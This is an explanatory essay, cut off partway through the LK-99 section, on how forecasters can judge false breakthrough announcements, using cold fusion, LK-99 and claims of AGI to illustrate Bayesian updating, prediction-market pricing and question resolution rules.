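# False Announcements of Long-Sought Breakthroughs: Cold Fusion, LK-99 and Claims That AGI Has Arrived

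## What a false announcement is and what a forecaster has to decide

Scientists and companies sometimes announce a long-sought technology before it exists. In 1989 two chemists in Utah said they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a tabletop cell, which became known as cold fusion. In 2023 a group in South Korea said that a compound it called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Neither claim held up. AI companies have since begun to make similar claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, so people dispute what the claim means as well as the evidence for it.

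A forecaster who sees such an announcement has to decide how likely the claim is to be true and whether, and by how much, to change the forecast of when the technology will arrive. If a betting market or forecasting website has an open question on the subject, the forecaster also has to decide whether the announcement settles it as yes. A badly worded question can resolve as yes because of a press release, even if the forecaster thinks the claim is 95 percent likely to be false and has left the arrival date unchanged.

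An announcement is a public claim that a long-awaited technology or result now exists. "We will have it within five years" is a prediction, not an announcement. An announcement is false if its claim was untrue at the time, whether through error, fraud or overstatement. If somebody makes a room-temperature superconductor in 2040, the 2023 announcement of LK-99 will still be false.

A replication is an attempt by people unconnected with the announcers to obtain the claimed result themselves. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "replicability" for work that gathers new data by similar methods, and "reproducibility" for reruns of the original data and code. A rerun retains any errors in the original data, whereas new measurements on a new sample can expose a contaminated specimen or a faulty instrument.

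### Error, fraud, overstatement and disputes over words

Some false announcements are honest errors. In September 2011, physicists in the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light from Geneva to an underground laboratory in Italy. The main cause turned out to be a loose fibre-optic cable. Fraud can look much the same to outsiders at first. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, published celebrated papers around 2001 on transistors made from organic molecules, and in 2002 an investigating committee found that he had fabricated data. In both cases, other laboratories' failure to reproduce the result counts against the claim. The announcers' own data deserve less weight when fraud is a realistic possibility, because someone committing fraud can make the data as clean as he likes.

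An overstatement exaggerates a real result. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but the announcement was false because the solutions it found were already published. The person who keeps the list of problems had not known about them.

Disagreements over words are the hardest to fit to the definition of a false announcement, because the claim may be true on one reading and false on another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the press "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether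 OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Two people who agree about everything GPT-6 Astra can do may still disagree about whether the AGI era has begun, and replication can't settle that disagreement.

### Probability, base rates and evidence

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, 417 forecasters answered a question about LK-99, *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023), and their combined forecast was 10 percent. The odds were therefore 0.10 divided by 0.90, or 1 to 9. To convert odds back to a probability, divide the first number by the sum of the two, which here gives 1/10.

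A base rate is the share of comparable past announcements that proved true. If one of 20 earlier announcements of the same type held up, the base rate is 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. A forecaster can sensibly start there before looking at the details of the new claim. The difficulty is deciding which announcements are comparable, since peer-reviewed papers may have a quite different base rate from press conferences.

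Evidence then moves the odds. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule for using it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives, is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a second laboratory reports the same effect within a week. The forecaster judges that this would happen 60 percent of the time if the claim were true and 6 percent if it were false, through shared mistakes or wishful reading of noisy data. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, which raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34 percent. The claim is still probably false because it started at only 5 percent. Some things that feel like evidence barely change the odds. If 90 percent of true announcements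 and 90 percent of false ones come from people who sound certain, their certainty has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

### Arrival dates, including never

An arrival-date forecast is a probability distribution over when a technology will first exist. Part of it may belong to no date. Medical statisticians meet the same problem with patients who will never relapse, and *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) gives a formula that carries over directly:

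S(t) = (1 − p) + p · S_u(t)

S(t) is the probability that a technology has not arrived by time t, and S_u(t) is the same probability given that it eventually arrives. The probability that it ever arrives is p, so the probability that it never arrives is 1 − p.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the technology never arrives, and an even chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives at all. Then S(2050) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of arrival by 2050 is 40 percent. Saying "my median is 2050" would be misleading, because that median assumes the technology arrives. The median of the whole forecast is later than 2050, and a forecaster who puts the chance of never above 50 percent has no median date.

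Forecasting websites often blur the difference between an event that happens late and one that never happens. Metaculus' *Will an attempted replication of LK-99 superconductivity be published before August 4* (2023) appeared next to a forecast, from 67 people, of when anyone would achieve superconductivity at room temperature and pressure. The central date was September 2052, and the range around it ran from October 2035 to some point beyond 2080. Any probability beyond the last date on such a scale covers both "in 2090" and "never". An event that misses the last date may also happen soon afterwards. Metaculus resolved a question on the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster as "later than 29 March 2022", and the booster flew in April 2023.

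### Market prices, forecasting platforms and resolvers

In a prediction market, people bet against one another on whether something will happen. On Polymarket, a large one, they trade shares that pay $1 if the stated outcome occurs and nothing if it does not. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) gives the example of a trader who paid 8 cents for a share in Donald Trump winning the 2024 US election. The trader gained 92 cents when Trump won, and would have lost the 8 cents if Trump had lost. Anyone who thought Trump's true chance was 12 percent had reason to buy at 8 cents, and such buying pushes the price up. This is why people commonly read a price of 8 cents as a chance of about 8 percent.

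A market price only approximates a probability, and the imprecision matters most at low prices, where many breakthrough claims trade. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades and calculated the average return on shares bought for less than 10 cents. They found a 19 percent loss when they pooled all the money spent, though that estimate is too noisy to exclude zero. The loss was 6 percent when they counted every market equally, and it became a 4 percent gain when they grouped related markets by event and counted the events equally. Applied to an 8-cent share, those averages imply a probability of roughly 6.5, 7.5 or 8.3 percent. An 8-cent price is therefore decent evidence that the probability is in the high single digits, but not of a more precise figure.

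Prices set in the first days after a piece of news call for more caution. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* describes a Polymarket market on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic in 2026. It stood at 19 percent after reports of an outbreak on a cruise ship in early May, and at 5 percent by the start of June. Heavy trading doesn't guarantee that early prices are accurate. An analysis of Polymarket and its rival Kalshi in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found that markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but it found no statistically significant relation between trading and accuracy in shorter markets.

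Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of placing bets. The site combines the probabilities into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and it scores each user once the outcome is known.

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms depend on resolution criteria, the written rules that determine whether a question resolves yes, no or to a particular date. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Small differences in wording can matter more than anything about the technology. On Metaculus, a question about whether anyone would publish an attempted replication of LK-99 before 4 August 2023 stood at 52 percent and resolved yes, while one about whether the first independent replication would confirm the discovery stood at 10 percent and resolved no. Polymarket warns its traders that a market's title only describes the question and that the rules determine how it resolves.

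The resolver is the person, panel, company or voting system that applies the criteria. Kalshi resolves its own contracts and, according to its *Market Outcomes*, uses each contract's rules and the information source named in them. At Metaculus only administrators can resolve a question, though the site appoints an outside individual or group to decide some important questions. Instead of answering yes or no, administrators can mark a question Ambiguous if the facts are too unclear, or Annulled if the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them.

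Polymarket's procedure is more elaborate. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands if nobody objects within two hours. An objection leads to a second proposal. If someone disputes that too, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote, and the whole process takes four to six days. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5 percent of proposals are disputed.

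A resolver can follow the rules and still pay out on a wrong figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, describes a Kalshi market on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience. The *New York Times* published a number minutes after the ceremony and a higher, correct one the next day. Kalshi paid on the earlier number because its rules referred to publication by a major news source. A question about a scientific breakthrough with the same wording could resolve on a false announcement in the same way.

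This affects how a forecaster should read a price. Suppose the claim has a 5 percent chance of being true and, if it is false, there is a 3 percent chance that the resolver will settle the question as yes anyway. A share is then worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 8 cents. Someone who read that price as the probability that the claim is true would overestimate the probability by more than half.

### What measurement can settle

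Physicists could settle cold fusion and LK-99 with instruments because they already agreed on what fusion and superconductivity are. Fusion of heavy hydrogen releases energy and particles that detectors can count. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* listed three tests. The material had to expel magnetic fields from its interior (the Meissner effect), undergo a phase change, and lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. A resistivity under roughly 10⁻¹¹ ohm-centimetres counted as zero.

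Even superconductivity has borderline cases. Traders asked what would happen if LK-99 superconducted only along one-dimensional regions inside an insulator, and the question's author decided to keep to the original tests. Manifold's *Is there a temperature and pressure at which LK-99 is superconducting?* defined "superconducting" as whatever physicists understood by it at the time, and resolved no. Deferring to physicists was safe because they share an understanding of the word.

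No such profession exists for AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to "human-level" as a yardstick because people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has fixed which tasks count or how to add them up. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the consequences of this using the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025 sources.

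Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on graded levels of capability, a human-style profile of mental abilities, or how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. The claim could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that the systems were replacing labour, and the sixth position was a rejection of the yes-or-no question. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts are open to challenge, but the disagreement among them is harder to dismiss because the definitions measure different things.

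A forecaster facing an AGI announcement therefore also has to estimate which definition of AGI the resolver will apply. Suppose the system has a 90 percent chance of meeting one definition and a 10 percent chance of meeting a stricter one, and the resolver is equally likely to apply either. The chance of a yes is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of definition. Learning which one the resolver will use would move the forecast to 90 or 10 percent without any new tests of the system.

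## Checking a claim against its own predictions: cold fusion in 1989

Cold fusion raised no such dispute over definitions. The first step in judging an announcement is to work out what else must happen if it is true. If a jar is producing heat by fusing deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, it must also be producing other things, and in 1989 anyone could work out what they were by hand from a table of nuclear reactions.

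Two electrochemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, built the cell, a jar of heavy water (water made with deuterium) and a dissolved lithium salt. Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (June 1989) described a platinum wire surrounding a palladium rod 10 centimetres long. A current between them split the heavy water into oxygen and deuterium, and the palladium absorbed deuterium. Pons and Fleischmann believed that nuclei inside the metal were fusing. They calculated the heat from the temperature difference between the cell and the water bath around it.

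Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced their cold fusion result at a press conference in Salt Lake City on 23 March 1989. The University of Utah's press release described heat so large that "it can only be attributed to a nuclear process", and Pons told reporters that a palladium wire gave out about four and a half times the energy they put in. Both statements appear in the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the report of a panel that examined the claim for the US Department of Energy. The scientific paper followed on 10 April and reported a more modest excess heat of 5 to 111 percent across nine cells.

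### What a watt of fusion must emit

Two deuterium nuclei fuse in one of two ways, about equally often. One produces helium-3, a neutron and 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The other produces tritium, a proton and 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV, or 5.85 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A watt is one joule per second, so one watt of heat needs

1 ÷ (5.85 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second.

Half of those 1.7 trillion reactions produce a neutron, or nearly a trillion neutrons a second. A third kind of reaction, which produces helium-4 and a gamma ray, is about ten million times rarer.

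Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues (1989), in *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates*, described an attempt at MIT to repeat the experiment. They used the Utah figures for a rod 4 millimetres thick, which were 1.4 watts of excess power and 32,000 neutrons a second from each cubic centimetre. The whole rod would then have given about 1.8 watts and 40,000 neutrons a second. Fusion at 1.8 watts should produce 1.5 trillion neutrons a second, nearly 40 million times as many. The reported neutrons account for only about 50 billionths of a watt. Pons and Fleischmann's paper gave the shortfall as a factor of about a billion, which roughly fits their largest heat claim, more than 10 watts per cubic centimetre.

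The missing neutrons would also have been dangerous. One metre from an unshielded one-watt cell, about 7 million neutrons a second would cross each square centimetre of a person's body. At roughly 3 × 10⁻¹¹ gray per neutron per square centimetre (the gray is a unit of absorbed radiation), they would deliver about three-quarters of a gray an hour. A whole-body dose of three to four gray kills about half of untreated people, so four or five hours beside the cell could have been fatal. Even if the surrounding water had stopped nine neutrons in ten, two days would have been enough, and Pons and Fleischmann reported running cells for more than 120 hours.

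Charles Barnes, a physicist at Caltech, made the same estimate when his colleagues put their first cell into a neutron detector. He recalled in Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989) that such a flux would have set off the laboratory's radiation alarms at once. He had already thought it unlikely, because a flux that large would have killed Pons and Fleischmann, who were still alive.

The two chemists replied that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process that did not emit neutrons in the usual proportion. The calculation does not rule out such a process, but the reply requires two extraordinary claims instead of one. The first is that deuterium fuses at room temperature at all. Its nuclei repel each other, and in palladium they sit at least 0.17 nanometres apart, compared with 0.074 in ordinary deuterium gas, which does not measurably fuse. The Energy Research Advisory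 Board found no known mechanism that could raise the fusion rate by the 40 to 50 orders of magnitude required. The second claim is that fusion in a metal yields different products, which the panel considered equally surprising.

The alternative reactions would also have had detectable effects. If every reaction produced tritium, the fast tritium nuclei would hit nearby deuterium and release about 100 million neutrons a second per watt. At that rate, the 1.8-watt rod would still have released more than 4,000 times the number reported. If every reaction produced helium-4, the helium should have stayed in the palladium. Caltech and the British laboratory at Harwell melted electrodes to look for it and found none, although they could have detected an amount several thousand times smaller than one watt of fusion would leave in an hour.

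### From the press conference to the panel's verdict

The Energy Research Advisory Board and Physics Today supply most of the dates below.

| Date in 1989 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Pons and Fleischmann hold their press conference. |
| 24 March | Caltech tests its first cell and finds no neutrons. |
| 10 April | The Utah paper appears. |
| 11 April | A Texas A&M group announces excess energy of 20 to 80 percent. |
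| April | Georgia Tech announces neutrons, then withdraws the claim. |
| Late April | A second Texas A&M group and a Stanford group report excess heat. Other laboratories report none. |
| 26 April | Pons and Fleischmann testify to Congress. The University of Utah's president suggests $25 million to $40 million in federal money. |
| 1 May | Caltech reports no excess heat at the American Physical Society meeting in Baltimore. |
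| 9 May | At the Electrochemical Society meeting in Los Angeles, several groups report excess heat. Pons and Fleischmann say at the meeting that they no longer trust their neutron data. |
| 23–25 May | At a workshop in Santa Fe, Texas A&M and Stanford report heat. Seven other institutions report none. |
| 19 June | The first Texas A&M group retracts its result during a visit by panel members. |
| July | The panel's draft interim report finds no convincing evidence. |
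| 8 November | The Energy Research Advisory Board approves the panel's final report. |

The neutron evidence failed first. Pons and Fleischmann had inferred neutrons from gamma rays, because hydrogen in the water bath captures slow neutrons and emits a gamma ray of 2.22 MeV. The MIT team found that the published peak at that energy was about half as wide as the narrowest peak that type of detector could produce. It also lacked the shoulder at 1.99 MeV that appears when gamma rays scatter off electrons in the detector and escape. The American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989) also listed the criticism that the neutron rate calculated from the gamma rays was 40 times too high.

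Pons and Fleischmann answered with a second spectrum and moved the peak to about 2.5 MeV, an energy they could not match to any nuclear reaction. Albagli and colleagues concluded that a fault in the analyser had produced this peak. From the same data they calculated that the cell could have emitted at most about 400 neutrons a second, a hundredth of the rate originally claimed.

Physicists at the University of Utah later monitored several cells in Pons's laboratory for 67 hours. They found no neutrons above background, with an upper limit of one per second from any cell. Because the cells were Pons's own, the result is hard to blame on a badly copied experiment.

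The panel counted five groups with published or submitted reports of excess heat and 13 that had looked for it and found none. On its laboratory visits, it never saw a cell that was supposedly producing excess heat at the time. It judged the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive" and recommended against special funding, but favoured modest support for well-designed experiments. Norman Ramsey, the Harvard physicist who co-chaired the panel, also got it to concede in a preamble that nobody could yet categorically prove or disprove every claim. Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask* quotes him explaining that "not persuasive" did not mean untrue.

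### Why the first confirmations misled

Heat was the main result that other laboratories seemed to confirm, and it is much harder to measure than neutrons. In the usual open cell, deuterium and oxygen bubble away and carry energy with them. Experimenters allowed for this by subtracting 1.53 volts times the current from the electrical input. A cell running at 5 volts and 1 ampere takes in 5 watts, and the gases should remove 1.53 watts, leaving 3.47 watts as heat. If a fifth of the gas recombines on exposed metal inside the cell, it returns about 0.3 watts, which looks like excess heat equal to 6 percent of the input.

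Albagli and colleagues compared the excess heat claimed in Utah with the heat that full recombination would release, and the claimed excess was smaller in seven of the nine cells. This doesn't prove that recombination produced the excess, and many laboratories measured the escaping gas to check for recombination, but it undercuts the argument that only a nuclear reaction could have supplied the heat. Closed cells avoid the problem because all the gas recombines inside them by design and the heat is included in the measurement. Most groups that used closed cells found no excess, and one laboratory that had reported large bursts of heat saw no more bursts after it switched to closed cells and better instruments.

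Controls were often missing or too few. The obvious control is an identical cell filled with ordinary water, but the original Utah paper had no control cells. The panel found no positive report with similar numbers of test and control cells, even though proponents agreed that only some cells worked. Someone who runs ten heavy-water cells and one ordinary-water cell has ten chances to see a fluctuation in heavy water and only one in ordinary water. Even a matched control could mislead, because the heavy-water solution conducts electricity only about half as well. At the same voltage, the ordinary-water cell produces more gas and loses more heat as vapour, which makes the heavy-water cell appear to run hot.

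Neutron counters produced false signals. Georgia Tech withdrew its claim after finding that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed, and other counters reacted to humidity or vibration. Sandia National Laboratories ran Utah-type cells for up to 45 days without finding heat, tritium or neutrons, but its summary for the Department of Energy (1989) listed "unexpected" false bursts of neutrons. On the first afternoon of Caltech's experiments, a Geiger counter grew louder whenever the researcher Reginald Penner stepped towards the cell, because it was picking up the radium paint on his watch.

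Some apparent support for Pons and Fleischmann came from work that made a different claim. Steven Jones of Brigham Young University reported about 0.06 neutrons a second from cells with titanium electrodes, and no heat. If he was right, he had made an interesting discovery in physics, but his fusion rate was 14 orders of magnitude too low to produce the heat they reported, so it gave almost no support to their announcement of a new energy source.

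Positive results also came out sooner. A group whose counter jumped could announce it that day, but a group that saw nothing first had to check whether it had built the wrong cell. Caltech's first cell contained the wrong electrolyte because the researchers were working from a newspaper story. They then varied the electrolyte and the palladium's thickness and preparation, and ran one set of cells for more than 450 hours. On 19 April they heard a rumour that the palladium had to be cast, and spent the night at a borrowed furnace. By then Texas A&M's positive result had been in the newspapers for a week. A few confirmations in April were likely whether or not the effect existed, so they were weak evidence for it.

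### The defenders' replies

Defenders of cold fusion argue that most of the failed replications never met the necessary conditions. Palladium normally absorbs about 0.7 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, and a long-standing claim is that fusion requires a ratio of at least 0.875. Michael McKubre's group at SRI International, a research institute in California, ran many experiments in the 1990s and, according to Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, detected excess heat only above such a threshold. This argument weakens the MIT result somewhat, since the MIT team later measured a ratio of only about 0.75 in its rod. But in 1989, groups that found excess heat and groups that didn't had reported the same range of ratios, 0.7 to 1.1. A low ratio also can't explain why cells that supposedly did produce heat emitted so few neutrons.

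A related defence is that some experiments failed because palladium varies from batch to batch. The panel looked for a link between the palladium used and the results, and did not find one. The groups reporting heat had used palladium from many sources, and when they sent cells or materials to other laboratories, the recipients usually did not see the effect.

Others blame institutional bias. Voss (1999), in *Whatever happened to cold fusion?*, recorded accusations that physicists working on conventional hot fusion were out to get the field. Those physicists did have money at stake, because in April 1989 a congressional subcommittee agreed to move $5 million from hot fusion to cold, though the full committee refused. Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* argues that academics have misjudged cold fusion for over 30 years. But bias cannot explain the failures of sponsors who wanted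 the effect to be real. The University of Utah closed its own cold fusion institute in 1991 after it failed to reproduce the earlier results. A Toyota-backed laboratory in France, which employed both Pons and Fleischmann, spent about £12 million before it closed in 1998.

The defenders got a second official hearing in 2004, when 18 scientists reviewed the best evidence from McKubre, the MIT theorist Peter Hagelstein and others. According to the Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004), the reviewers split about evenly on whether the excess power was real. Two-thirds of those who commented on nuclear reactions found the evidence for them inconclusive, one found it convincing and the rest were somewhat convinced. The proponents reported helium-4 in five of 16 heat-producing cells, at levels close to background, and some reviewers suspected contamination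 from air. Most reviewers noted that the effect had not grown in over a decade of work.

Beaudette (2005), a defender of the field, emphasized that half the reviewers found the evidence for heat compelling. Hagelstein disputed the Energy Department's count in Scientific American's *Back to Square One* and said the department had understated the reviewers' optimism. Even on the favourable reading, the reviewers were far more willing to accept unexplained heat than to accept fusion as its cause.

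From 2015, Google spent $10 million on a more direct test by a team of about 30 researchers, including the chemist Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, Nature, 2019) reported that the team had yet to find any evidence of the effect. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) reports that the team tested 420 samples of nickel powder, which Italian researchers had said produced excess heat, and found none. Weeks of experiments modelled on work at Los Alamos in the 1990s produced no extra tritium. However, the team exceeded the 0.875 threshold only twice in several dozen attempts to load palladium. Its results are therefore strong evidence against the nickel and tritium claims but only weak evidence against the claim about highly loaded palladium.

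ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, then held a workshop in November 2021, where Greco (2021) went over the earlier official reviews in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*. In February 2023 the agency announced $10 million for eight projects to find out whether low-energy nuclear reactions, the field's preferred name for cold fusion, occur at all. Officials considered the question worth a modest sum, but the grants are not evidence that the effect is real. In an earlier survey for the Pentagon, the Naval Research Laboratory had called more investment premature.

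### The 2025 result and later work

In August 2025 Kuo-Yi Chen, Berlinguette and colleagues reported in Nature that electrochemistry had increased the rate of deuterium fusion in palladium. Unlike Pons and Fleischmann, they used a particle accelerator to produce the fusion, so the result does not vindicate the 1989 claim. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) describes a small accelerator that fires deuterium ions into one side of a palladium foil. Some of the ions hit deuterium already in the metal and fuse with it, as they did in a 1934 experiment by Mark Oliphant and Ernest Rutherford. An electrochemical cell like the one used in 1989 pushes more deuterium into the other side of the foil. Switching on the cell raised the fusion rate by 15 percent, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points according to the preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced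 nuclear fusion of deuterium*.

The result shows that electrochemical loading gives the ion beam more deuterium to hit. According to UBC, one volt achieved loading that would otherwise take 800 atmospheres of pressure. The experiment does not show that deuterium fuses in palladium without a beam, that a cell can produce unexplained heat, or that fusion in a metal yields unusual products. The apparatus produced about a billionth of a watt from 15 watts of input (Nature Asia, 2025). By the arithmetic above, that much fusion power emits about 850 neutrons a second, and the team measured its effect by counting neutrons. A cell producing a watt by the same reactions would emit about a billion times as many, which could hardly have escaped notice.

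In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Davis, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported fusion in palladium and titanium foils loaded with deuterium, at rates up to a quintillion (10¹⁸) times those of bare nuclei, according to an announcement that Marlin (2026) reposted on a forum for nuclear workers. The comparison applies at energies below 2,500 electronvolts, where bare nuclei almost never fuse, so even a quintillion-fold increase can leave a very low rate. That upper limit is also about 100,000 times the typical energy of an atom at room temperature. Berkeley Lab (2026) has described a related method in which alpha particles from a radioactive source trigger fusion in a deuterium-loaded metal. That method emits the protons and neutrons expected from fusion, which Pons and Fleischmann's cells did not emit in anything like the numbers their claimed heat required.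 The newer work makes it more plausible that metals assist fusion, but it does not support the 1989 claim that fusion in a room-temperature cell produced watts of heat.

### What a forecaster could have known, and when

Ordinary deuterium fusion at the claimed power would have produced enough neutrons to kill the experimenters, who were in good health. By the evening of 24 March 1989, a careful forecaster could have worked this out and put the probability of such fusion well below 1 percent. The heat could still have come from an unknown nuclear process or a measurement error, but an unknown process would have required physicists to be wrong about both the rate of fusion and its products. Caltech's failure to find neutrons that day added little evidence, because nobody there knew what was in the Utah cell.

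A month after the press conference, the evidence for cold fusion looked weaker despite encouraging news. Texas A&M and Stanford had reported heat, and the Stanford result deserved some weight because the group saw heat only in heavy water. But the Utah paper, now available, reported only a tiny fraction of the neutrons that the claimed fusion should have produced. Georgia Tech had withdrawn its confirmation, and many of the careful experiments that would find no effect were still running. Most importantly, no laboratory had measured both heat and a matching quantity of fusion products in the same cell.

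By late November a forecaster had the panel's count of five groups for the claim and 13 against, the results from closed cells, and the search in Pons's laboratory. This evidence justified treating the announcement as false and giving cold fusion almost no weight in a forecast of energy supply. Some results remained unexplained, including occasional tritium and a few large bursts of heat that nobody had documented in writing. A forecasting question on whether the panel would find convincing evidence of cold fusion would have resolved no that month, but one on whether scientists had disproved every cold fusion claim would have stayed open because the panel declined to go that far.

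## Following replications and betting odds: LK-99 in 2023

A forecaster could check cold fusion against its own predictions with a page of arithmetic, but could not do the same for LK-99 because no accepted theory rules out superconductivity at room temperature. The evidence had to come from laboratories that made the compound and measured it. The published recipe was easy to follow, as it takes lead, copper and phosphorus compounds and about four days of furnace time, with no high pressure. Dozens of groups tried it within a month, and thousands of people bet on what they would find.

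### What a superconductor must show

A superconductor should show zero resistance, the Meissner effect (the expulsion of magnetic fields) and a phase transition, which usually appears as a sharp jump in heat capacity. Physicists look for several of these signs together because any one measurement can be misleading. A bad electrical contact can make resistance seem to vanish, and many ordinary materials are diamagnetic, meaning they weakly repel a magnet.

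The highest critical temperature then known at ordinary pressure was about 135 kelvin (K), or −138 °C, according to *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9<x<1.1) containing Cu2S* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim, who led the work on LK-99 at the Quantum Energy Research Centre, a Seoul start-up, claimed a critical temperature of about 400 K, or 127 °C, for the material.

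Their evidence fell well short of the usual standard. Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023), in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, counted five main items in the team's two preprints (papers posted online before peer review):

- a video of a sample partly levitating over a magnet
- strong diamagnetism up to 350 K
- a shift in the diamagnetism near 400 K
- a sharp drop in resistance at about the same temperature
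- sudden jumps in voltage as the current through the sample rose

These results were suggestive, but none established zero resistance or a Meissner effect, and neither preprint showed the expected jump in heat capacity.

The resistance data had a visible problem, because the drop the team reported stopped well above zero. The journalist Dan Garisto reported in *Nature* in August 2023 that the team had noted a tenfold drop at 104.8 °C, from about 0.02 to 0.002 ohm-centimetres. The lower figure is more than a thousand times the resistivity of copper, and 200 million times the value that counted as zero in Manifold's main LK-99 question. A physicist commenting on Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *my current lk99 questions* (2023) noticed that an earlier paper by the team had plotted the same data 0.02 ohm-centimetres lower, which brought the curve to zero.

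The magnetic data, by contrast, were too strong. A superconductor that expels all of a magnetic field has a susceptibility of −1/4π in the units the team used, and no material can have a stronger response. The team published a value larger in magnitude, which Habamahoro and colleagues called unphysical. One physicist replying to Yudkowsky first considered the magnetic data nearly impossible without superconductivity, then added that a calibration error could explain them.

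### From the preprints to the committee's verdict

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 July 2023 | Two preprints appear within hours of each other. Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim are authors of both. |
| 26 July | Hyun-Tak Kim, an author of the second preprint, says the first has "many defects" and that a colleague posted it without his permission. |
| 28 July | Young-Wan Kwon, who posted the first preprint, presents the work at Korea University. Hyun-Tak Kim gives the *New York Times* a new levitation video. |
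| 31 July | India's National Physical Laboratory posts the first replication attempt and finds no superconductivity at room temperature. Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posts a calculation of LK-99's electronic structure. |
| 1 August | A researcher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology posts a video of a tiny flake tilting over a magnet. |
| 2 August | The Korean Society of Superconductivity and Cryogenics forms a verification committee. |
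| Early August | Southeast University in China reports resistance too low for its instruments to measure below 110 K. |
| 7 August | Peking University explains the partial levitation by ordinary magnetism. |
| 8 August | The Chinese Academy of Sciences reports the effect of copper sulfide. |
| 14 August | A Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart reports that pure crystals of LK-99 are insulators. |
| 14 September | The Korean committee announces that none of six laboratories has seen superconductivity. |
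| 13 December | The committee publishes its final report and finds no evidence for the claim. |

Physics World reported that physicists were intrigued but sceptical from the start, partly because of recent retractions in the field. *Nature* had withdrawn a claim of room-temperature superconductivity by the American physicist Ranga Dias the year before. A quarrel over credit between the researchers behind the two preprints added to the doubts, although it is weak evidence about the material because people with a real discovery also fight over credit.

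Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023) quickly published the first replication attempt, *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99*. They followed the Korean heat treatment and found neither bulk superconductivity nor the reported diamagnetism at room temperature. They qualified the result with "as of now", and a single failure could still have been due to a badly made sample. Within about a week, the same laboratory posted a second paper with a firmer title, *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023).

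Griffin's calculation, which appeared on the same day as the first replication, caused far more excitement. She used density functional theory, a standard way to approximate how electrons behave in a solid. The calculation gave "flat bands", in which electrons move slowly and interact strongly, as they do in some superconductors. It assumed a crystal structure that nobody had confirmed. A specialist in such simulations replied to Yudkowsky that many materials with similar features superconduct only at around 20 K, and that in some, magnetism or a structural distortion suppresses superconductivity entirely. He called the calculation evidence in favour, "but very weak". Garisto reported that US and European researchers later measured the structure with precise X-ray imaging and found that the flat bands came from electrons fixed in place, which cannot carry a supercurrent.

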